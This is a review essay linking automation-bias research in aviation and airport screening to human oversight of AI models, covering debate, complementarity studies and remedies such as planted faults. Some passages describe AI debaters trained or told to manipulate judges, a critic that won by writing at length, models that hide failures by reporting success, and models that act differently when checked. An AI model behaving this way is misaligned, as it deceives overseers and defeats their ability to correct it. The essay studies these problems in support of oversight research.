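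People may not judge individual answers in future training either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the rules. Human evaluators would then do a job much like supervisory control, overseeing automatic judges whose individual verdicts nobody has time to check.

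## Do evaluators accept wrong AI answers as pilots accept wrong automated advice?

A human evaluator usually sees the AI model's answer before deciding whether it is right, and so is in much the same position as a pilot whose computer has just recommended an action. In the 1990s, psychologists who studied pilots in this position described what they called automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, and so to miss the machine's errors or follow them.

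People make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The research on complacency dealt mainly with omissions. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI model is closer to an error of commission.

### Following a computer against the instruments

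*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. A report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a certain point on a map. There were 100 of these events in all.

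Half the students had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by checking instruments they knew they could trust.

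On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still did what it told them, even though they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The unaided students did better only on the events where the aid failed. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) nevertheless argued that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design.

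The aided students' own watching and checking gained them less than one point over always following the aid. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The aided students corrected an average of 5.6 of its 12 errors, but they also got 5 of the other 88 events wrong.

### Colleagues, professionals and training

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the same three researchers tested whether a second person would help, with 48 students flying alone and another 96 flying in pairs. Pairs missed as many of the aid's six silent failures as people on their own. The average was 1.85, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same failure less than 10 per cent of the time.

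The two people in each pair were probably not watching independently. Skitka notes that people often put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems during the flights, so the experiment does not show how much a second person with no other task could help.

Some students received training that described automation bias and told them to verify every instruction. They made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission, probably because a silent failure, unlike an instruction, doesn't prompt people to check anything.

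Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that telling them they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to recall confirming signs that had never appeared.

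In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The experiment with crews, however, suggests that training can at least reduce one half of the problem. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that the usual diagnosis of "over-reliance" covers several different mechanisms, and that training, the favourite remedy, addresses only some of them.

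### When is checking better than accepting?

The students did barely better than their own aid, which suggests a test for any kind of oversight. Deferring to the machine, which means accepting its answer without independent judgement, takes no effort, so an evaluator's checking is worthwhile only if it produces better results than deferring would.

Consider questions with two possible answers. The model is right with probability *a*. The evaluator rejects wrong answers at rate *d* and right answers at rate *f*, and chooses the other option after each rejection. Then:

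accuracy with the evaluator = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Deference gives an accuracy of *a*. Subtracting that leaves the evaluator's contribution:

gain over deference = (1 − a)d − af

This is positive only if:

d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the model gives for each wrong one. If that number is 19, the evaluator has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. The last column below is for an evaluator who rejects 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of correct ones, a ratio of 6.

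| Model's accuracy | Ratio d/f must exceed | Accuracy after this evaluator's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 82.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.7% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in all three rows, but adds 7.5 points to the weakest model's accuracy and takes more than 9 points off the strongest one's. The same evaluator would leave accuracy unchanged for a model that is right about 86 per cent of the time. Even an evaluator who catches every mistake the 99 per cent model makes will lower its accuracy if they reject more than about one in 99 of its right answers.

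Questions with more than two options are harder still, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the evaluator then finds the right one.

### Research that strengthens belief in wrong answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who question an AI model do better than they would by simply accepting its answers. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave an answer, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5 and could then change their answer. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

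The participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the chatbot's direct answer every time. They ended up with the right answer in 72 (37.5 per cent) of the 192 cases where the direct answer was wrong, and they rejected about 18 per cent of the chatbot's right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot changed to the right answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself afterwards, so those successes owed little to the participants' judgement.

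Recchia's participants accepted 62.5 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions. The rates are similar, but the causes probably differ. Students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the events it failed to flag, so the aid made people worse at something they could easily do. On their own, Recchia's participants scored only a little better than chance. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time has good reason to accept the answers of a chatbot that is right 75 per cent of the time. Much of what looks like automation bias in an evaluator may therefore be a reasonable response to not knowing the subject.

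In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people a much better chance to check the AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Every freelancer saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

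People with the list scored 73 per cent and people without it 74 per cent, so neither group did better than deference would have. The lists may have been poor, because experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research well. Ten other people, who never saw GPT-4's answers, scored 73 per cent as a group. Two of them got 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, but another two got 50 and 58 per cent.

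After doing their own research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a later batch of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and confirming each one may have made participants more confident in the whole answer.

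This differs from the usual cockpit error. Skitka's students could have avoided their errors by looking at the gauges, but the freelancers examined the answers for 20 minutes at a time and still grew more confident in wrong ones. Telling evaluators to check more carefully might therefore not help them.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people using a chatbot had outscored both the chatbot alone and people working without it. Participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues think many participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

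That strategy can work well without any skill at evaluating answers. Suppose someone knows 40 per cent of the answers and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, 60 per cent of which are right. That person would score 76 per cent, close to the 75.4 per cent that Bowman and colleagues reported. But the advantage shrinks as models learn what people know.

The reanalysis is only suggestive. People probably asked more questions when the exam question was hard, which would produce the same pattern even if their questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the reanalysis does not explain the gains on questions about long stories.

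### When people and models make different mistakes

People can improve on a model that is better than they are, as long as the people and the model make different mistakes and someone can tell whose answer to use. Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study that achieved complementarity in judging whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search was right 87.7 per cent of the time. People working alone averaged 75.1 per cent, and several people voting reached 80.6 per cent.

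The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it reached the same verdict. When no more than 62 per cent of the usable runs agreed, they used the people's vote instead. They did this for 280 sentences, on which the fact-checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. Across all the sentences, the combined method was right 89.3 per cent of the time. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose a cut-off that gave close to the best result on these same sentences.

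This worked because deference was easier to beat on the doubtful sentences. On the full set, the fact-checker gave about seven right verdicts for each wrong one, so people needed a ratio above 7 to improve on it. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they needed a ratio of only about 1.5.

Jain and colleagues then gave people ten versions of the fact-checker's output to help with the doubtful sentences. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only search results and quotations helped them when the fact-checker was right, did not hurt them when it was wrong, and raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that steered them towards a verdict made their judgements worse.

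Later studies with more varied tasks found much smaller gains from combining human and AI answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9 per cent and the people's majority vote scored 49.9 per cent. Choosing between the two answers by confidence scored 69.3 per cent, a gain over the model alone that was far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. One reason was that the model's confidence on the deception questions did not predict whether it was right.

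On the questions where the model was least sure, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Seeing the two answers mostly led people to adopt the model's correct answers, and did little to help them catch its errors.

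Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a clearer version of the same problem. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of which involved typical oversight work, such as spotting a deceptive model or an unsafe plan. Committees of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent. The committees and the model made such different mistakes that someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 per cent.

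One form of help showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Another used a Gemini model to divide the task into parts and fill in most of them.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committees without help | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| With three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| With Gemini dividing the task | 64.5% | 21.8% |

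The overall figures were better with the second method. But people's value as overseers lies in correcting the model's mistakes, and they corrected about two-fifths fewer of them with either kind of help. On one set of detailed but unsafe plans for AI agents, committees gave the right verdict 89.7 per cent of the time without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's answers and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's method. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences, though the pattern was the same with both methods.

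None of the automatic methods tested for choosing between the committee's answer and the model's reliably achieved the available gain. On average, even the best choices scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

### Two debate experiments with opposite headlines

Debate is meant to prevent this kind of agreement by having a second model argue against the wrong answer. Two studies from October 2026 tested debate on people and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

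In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

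The improvement looks smaller when compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group happened to start well below that level, so some of the rise could have come from people answering afresh. Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when participants' answers were combined and weighted by confidence.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, and the five commercial models answered 85 to 93 per cent of the questions correctly before any debate. A person who asked any of these models directly and accepted its answer would have been far more likely to be right than one who read the debate. The experiment shows that debate can correct people's beliefs, but it does not show that people who judge debates can oversee a model of this quality.

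In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement: an early claim that framed the rest of the argument, a logical fallacy, jargon or length. Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the tactic, and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect did. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

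The tactics moved people's choices towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side had used a tactic, and those who could were less likely to believe it.

Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier.

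Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation. Debate could improve people's judgement and still leave them open to manipulation, so both studies could be right.

The debaters also had different instructions. Carro and colleagues assigned theirs an answer to defend and asked for a consistent line of argument. Liu and colleagues told theirs to use manipulative tactics, and kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way. Because of this selection, 8.6 points is a poor estimate of the effect of an average attempt at manipulation. It may be a better estimate for trained debaters, since training also selects for tactics that win. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the critic learned to win by writing at length,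 without being instructed to.

The type of question may also have affected the results. The truth about supersonic airliners connects with other things people know, so a good argument can remind them of something that settles the question. A detective story contains only the evidence its author included, often to mislead the reader. Liu and colleagues also used the innocent character whom most readers had suspected as the rival suspect. Neither study varied the topic and the tactics together, so we don't yet know how much each contributed.

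### What can an evaluator add as models improve?

For some of these experiments, the published figures allow a rough comparison between the ratio people reached and the ratio they needed to do better than they would have by deferring. In experiments with more than two options, *d* counts only the wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

| Who did the checking | Model or aid was right | Ratio needed | Ratio reached |
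|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's students with the flight aid | 88% | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Recchia and colleagues' online participants | 75% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Shi and colleagues' committees, without help | 65% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Shi and colleagues' committees, with Sonnet's answers | 65% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Only the students did better than they would have by always deferring, and they had gauges and a map that were always right. No group came close to the ratio of 19 that a 95 per cent accurate model would require. Most of these evaluators were members of the public, and specialists would probably do better in their own subjects. But as models improve, the ratio evaluators need rises steeply and the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, so an evaluator who was useful can become harmful without losing any skill.

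Human checking can still be useful, because the condition treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio is divided by *k*. For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, if accepting a wrong answer is 50 times as harmful, the ratio falls from 99 to about 2, which Recchia and colleagues' participants only just reached. People may therefore be useful for checking whether a plan is dangerous, even if they would make the same model's answers to ordinary questions worse.

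In training, an evaluator who accepts everything provides no signal, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward. Ratings can improve a model on average as long as evaluators reject wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones (a ratio of just over 1). But even when the average is favourable, most evaluators can still prefer particular kinds of mistake to the correct answer, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers show that careful research does not always expose these mistakes.

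The condition also assumes that someone knows how accurate the model is. Developers can measure accuracy on questions with known answers, but the result may not hold for questions that nobody can answer independently, or if the model behaves differently when it detects signs that its answers will be checked. People who defer to a model will not notice if its accuracy falls.

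## Which remedies work, and have they been tried on AI?

Human factors researchers have proposed many ways to keep people from missing a machine's errors, and have tested several in flight simulators and at airport checkpoints. Few have been properly tested on people who oversee AI. An October 2026 study of programmers recorded where their checking failed, which is what a remedy would have to fix, but it did not test one.

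### How programmers miss an AI agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent that edited the code directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the check did not catch. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

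Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check.

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
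| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined a relevant risk. They reran the example they had been given, for instance, or asked the agent to check its own work.

One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. To find the defect this way, a participant had to think of refunds, which general diligence does not guarantee.

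Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks. The overall figure of 39 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for other programs.

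### Practising without the machine

If skill at the task helps people catch errors, an obvious remedy is for them to keep practising it. Bainbridge proposed a period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice. She thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions needed a realistic one. Still pictures of a control panel could teach people to recognise only faults that show in steady readings.

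Aviation has adopted both forms of practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable. It also issued a rule requiring simulator training, from 2019, in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The crew of Air France 447 had faced both problems.

The evidence for practice is mostly indirect. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent flying predicted manual skill better than total experience did, but they compared fleets and did not assign pilots to extra practice. Practice may also fail to carry over to new problems. In Casner's study, pilots who sometimes rehearsed puzzling faults handled unfamiliar ones no better than the other pilots did.

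Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI do regular exercises without it, but they do not test the proposal. The more the AI helps, the more output is lost during these exercises. If AI doubles a programmer's output, working without it one day in ten reduces total output by 5 per cent. If AI multiplies output by ten, the reduction is 9 per cent. That loss may be worth accepting to maintain a skill that an employer needs, but an employer who judges programmers by output has a reason to cancel the practice day.

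### Handing the task back at intervals

Handing a task back to a person for a few minutes is meant to restore attention within a single session, whereas practice is meant to preserve a skill over months. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested such handbacks in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions, in which people steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engines. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. For everyone else, the automation kept the task throughout.

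All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had received the task back caught significantly more failures than before. This is one of the better results for any remedy, because the improvement continued after the automation resumed the task. The experiment was too short to show whether the improvement would last a working day.

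Switching between automated and manual control also has drawbacks. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) found no loss of performance when 24 non-pilots returned to manual control. But in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found that workload rose when operators had to decide for themselves when to switch.

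*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of systems that shift work between person and machine. On measures related to safety, such as responding to failures, the average benefit was about 0.3 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55), so the typical person using such a system would do better than about 62 per cent of people without one. Systems that switched when the operator's performance dropped had the smallest and least consistent benefits, possibly because people felt the machine was correcting them. Most of the systems studied did more than hand a task back from time to time, so the average is only a rough guide to how well handing tasks back works.

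The Polish colonoscopy study comes closest to a trial with AI, although nobody designed it as one. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate in those procedures fell. It is doubtful that the AI caused the drop, but if it did, frequent unaided work did not prevent it.

Handing work back may also take much more time with AI. The simulator pilots went without automation for ten minutes out of 90. If an agent can write a program in ten minutes that would take a person a day, handing back even one such program takes up a day of that person's time. A person who could not write the program at all would gain very little from being asked to.

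### Planting faults

Airports use threat image projection to address the rarity of real threats. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get a message if they miss it. They also get one when they catch a planted item or raise an alarm about a bag that has none, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005). The planted images raise the share of bags that appear to contain prohibited items to about 2 to 4 per cent, according to CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre for airport security.

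The idea of planting threats is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. When threats are very rare, people become reluctant to raise an alarm, as Mackworth's watchers may have done. Planted threats should make alarms worthwhile again and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

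Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was deliberately made to fail. Threat image projection, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags, largely avoids this problem because the planted threat appears to be in the bag rather than a fault in the X-ray machine, and the screener soon learns that it was fake.

However, screeners may learn to spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from one airport. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34 per cent looked unrealistic, for instance because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for items planted among loose belongings in a tray and 8 per cent for items in bags.

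*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners, in which threats at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this clue, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8 per cent of planted threats instead of 11.7 per cent, so the clue raises their measured detection rate only slightly. Neither experiment compared screeners who see planted images with screeners who don't, so they cannot show how much the images improve the detection of real threats.

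Planted faults are more clearly useful for measurement. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few planted images. CASRA (2018) describes a study that used planted images to show that detection fell after ten minutes when screeners were busy. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of work at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over a session.

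Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving people who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge's warning applies more strongly here, because the planted errors would appear in the work of the machine that people are learning to trust. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, and a manager turns 30 of the right answers into wrong ones. The evaluator now sees 24 right answers for every wrong one instead of 99. An evaluator who adjusts to that rate will reject too many of the model's unaltered answers. Telling people about each planted error straight afterwards would help them discount it.

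Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' results bear on planting faults as a remedy, though they did not plant faults for that purpose. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the effect is real, a planted fault keeps people alert only very briefly, so managers would have to plant faults constantly. But only six people had a task in between, the tasks differed, and overall people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

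More encouragingly, people fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results. They checked no more often, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Airport screeners get the same kind of feedback. However, every participant in the study received feedback, so practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement. One participant said the results suggested there "might be a trap in the questions", and people who expect traps in an experiment may not look for them at work.

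### Deciding before seeing the advice

Evaluators can also record their own answer before they see the machine's. This is meant to stop them from using the machine's answer as a starting point, and it forces them to give the question some thought.

Unlike most of the other remedies, this one has been tested directly on people using AI. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own decision first. As a group, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

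The remedy may do little for someone who does not know the subject. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, all participants answered before they questioned the chatbot, and they still accepted most of its wrong answers.

Deciding first helps mainly because a disagreement tells the evaluator where to look. How much it tells them depends on how good their own answers are. Take questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, and an evaluator whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's:

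| Evaluator's own accuracy | Share of answers on which they disagree | Chance that the model is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 32% |
| 55% | 45.5% | 6% |

The more accurate evaluator can find 90 per cent of the model's errors by rechecking one answer in seven. The weaker evaluator has to recheck almost half of the answers, and the model is hardly more likely to be wrong on those than on the rest. Both evaluators do the whole task before seeing the model's answer, which gives up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

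### Displays that show the machine's limits

A display could direct people's attention without making them do all the work first. Bainbridge relayed a 1977 suggestion to wire a control room's most important readings directly to the display and use the computer only for detail. Operators would then still know what the plant was doing if the computer was wrong.

Jain and colleagues tested something similar with AI in a fact-checking study. People did better when they saw only the evidence than when they also saw the AI's verdict. Showing evidence may therefore be safer than showing conclusions, although its benefit faded with practice.

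In the same study, the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least consistent made up 15 per cent of the total but contained about 47 per cent of its errors. A display that flagged these sentences as uncertain would save people a great deal of work. But more than half of the errors were in the other sentences, which people might then check less carefully.

General warnings seem to be weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that passing the automatic check did not guarantee correct code. One participant still said they "assumed the solution was correct" when the tests passed. The researchers suggest that future systems show which requirements nobody has tested. A note that no test covers refunds, for example, would be more useful to a programmer than a reminder to be careful, but the researchers have not yet tried such a display.

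Overseers want to know more about the AI's limits. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The researchers used these sessions to design better displays, not to measure whether such displays help overseers catch more errors.

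### Are people the part that needs fixing?

Most of these remedies try to make an unreliable person more reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker think human factors research goes wrong here. They argue that the field adopted engineers' view of people as components, and therefore treats variation in how people work as a fault to remove. In their account, training and procedures either restrict people to what a designer expects or stretch them to fit what the designer has built.

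They call the result the "Worker-as-Imagined", someone who follows instructions exactly but improvises whenever the instructions fail. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the nose down, partly so the aircraft would handle like earlier models and pilots would not need new training. Pilots did not know the software existed, and it contributed to two fatal crashes. No procedure covered what the pilots had to do, and nobody had given them the knowledge to work it out.

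The programming study partly supports this criticism. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the program ignored capital letters, wrote a test for it and found that the code failed. A fixed checklist would have caught that defect only if its author had thought of capital letters. But other participants trusted the automatic check and stopped. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that such variation has to stay within acceptable limits, but they offer no way to tell in advance whether it will be useful or harmful. They do suggest asking workers what gets in their way and which required step seems most pointless.

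Their argument applies most to remedies that standardise how people check. It applies less to planted faults, which can be used to test whether people catch an error without telling them how to check. Practice and deciding first also leave people free to notice problems nobody planned for.

### What could survive a large gap in ability?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotations, audits and planted errors keep working even as an overseer's judgement deteriorates, because they do not rely on that judgement in the moment. This is a good reason to use them with tired people, but a rested evaluator who cannot recognise a subtle mistake will still miss it. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on the overseer's ability to identify them, and that people may sometimes be unable to oversee effectively.

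| Remedy | What it depends on | Effect if the model is far more capable than the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and handing the task back | The evaluator can do the task | Preserves a skill that is no longer sufficient |
| Deciding first | The evaluator is usually right | Disagreements no longer point to the model's errors |
| Displaying evidence | The evaluator can interpret it | Helps only with the parts the evaluator understands |
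| Displaying uncertainty | The model is less certain when it is wrong | Still shows where errors are likely, but not what they are |
| Planting errors in the model's work | Whoever plants an error knows that it is wrong | Still measures how often evaluators catch errors of that kind |
| Giving the model tasks with a known outcome | The tester controls the outcome | Still exposes false reports |
| Forbidding certain actions | Someone can say in advance what is unacceptable | Still limits the harm, if the model cannot get around the ban |

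The last three do not require an evaluator who can recognise the right answer to a hard question. Someone who could not write a proof can still spoil a correct one by changing a line. But planted mistakes may be much easier to find than those a capable model makes, which is a more serious version of the airports' problem with unrealistic images. Debate and AI critics are instead meant to extend what the evaluator can recognise.

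Tests with a known outcome avoid the problem by checking the model instead of the person. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a tester deletes a file and then asks an agent to summarise it. The only honest response is that the file is missing, and anyone can tell whether the agent gives that response, however capable the agent is. Such a test can catch a model that invents results, but it gives much less assurance about a model that can detect the test, or about work whose correct outcome nobody knows.

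## How closely do the two problems match?

Much of what Bainbridge wrote about supervising a computer in a chemical plant also applies to supervising an AI model. The biggest differences arise because developers train AI models on people's judgements of their work, which nobody did with a plant computer.

| Human factors research | AI oversight | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators cannot check a computer that decides better than they do | Evaluators cannot judge answers beyond their own ability | Close, but engineers could read the plant computer's rules |
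| Operators see the plant on displays that the computer generates | Users see an agent's work through its own plans and summaries | Close, but training can also shape the summaries |
| Nobody notices when the alarm stops working | Nobody notices when an AI monitor misses something | Close, but two AI models are likely to share faults |
| A computer should use methods its monitor can follow | Developers read a model's written reasoning | Partial, because the text may omit what determined the answer |
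| Automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it | A model can hide a failure by reporting success | Partial, because a model can adapt to the checks |
| Operators lose skill and attention | Evaluators may lose them too | Close, but scalable oversight researchers seldom study it |
| No counterpart | Training rewards whatever evaluators approve, including mistakes they miss | New |

### Judging a better decision-maker

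Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible because engineers had installed the computer to make decisions for which human judgement was inadequate. AI safety researchers met the same difficulty when they moved from studying evaluators who lack the time to judge an AI's work to studying those who lack the ability.

The computer Bainbridge described was easier to supervise in one respect. Engineers could fully specify its decisions, so they could review the rules beforehand even though the operator could not check them in real time. Nobody can review an AI model this way because, as Endsley points out, a system that learns from data has no distinct rules to inspect, and even its developers often don't know which features of a situation it relies on.

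Bainbridge also noted that a monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, where readings should follow a planned course over time, this takes special training or a special display, but the plan at least provides a standard to check against. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. One example is deciding what a research paper implies.

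They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because asking more people produces the same mistake. Their example is the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, carried light.

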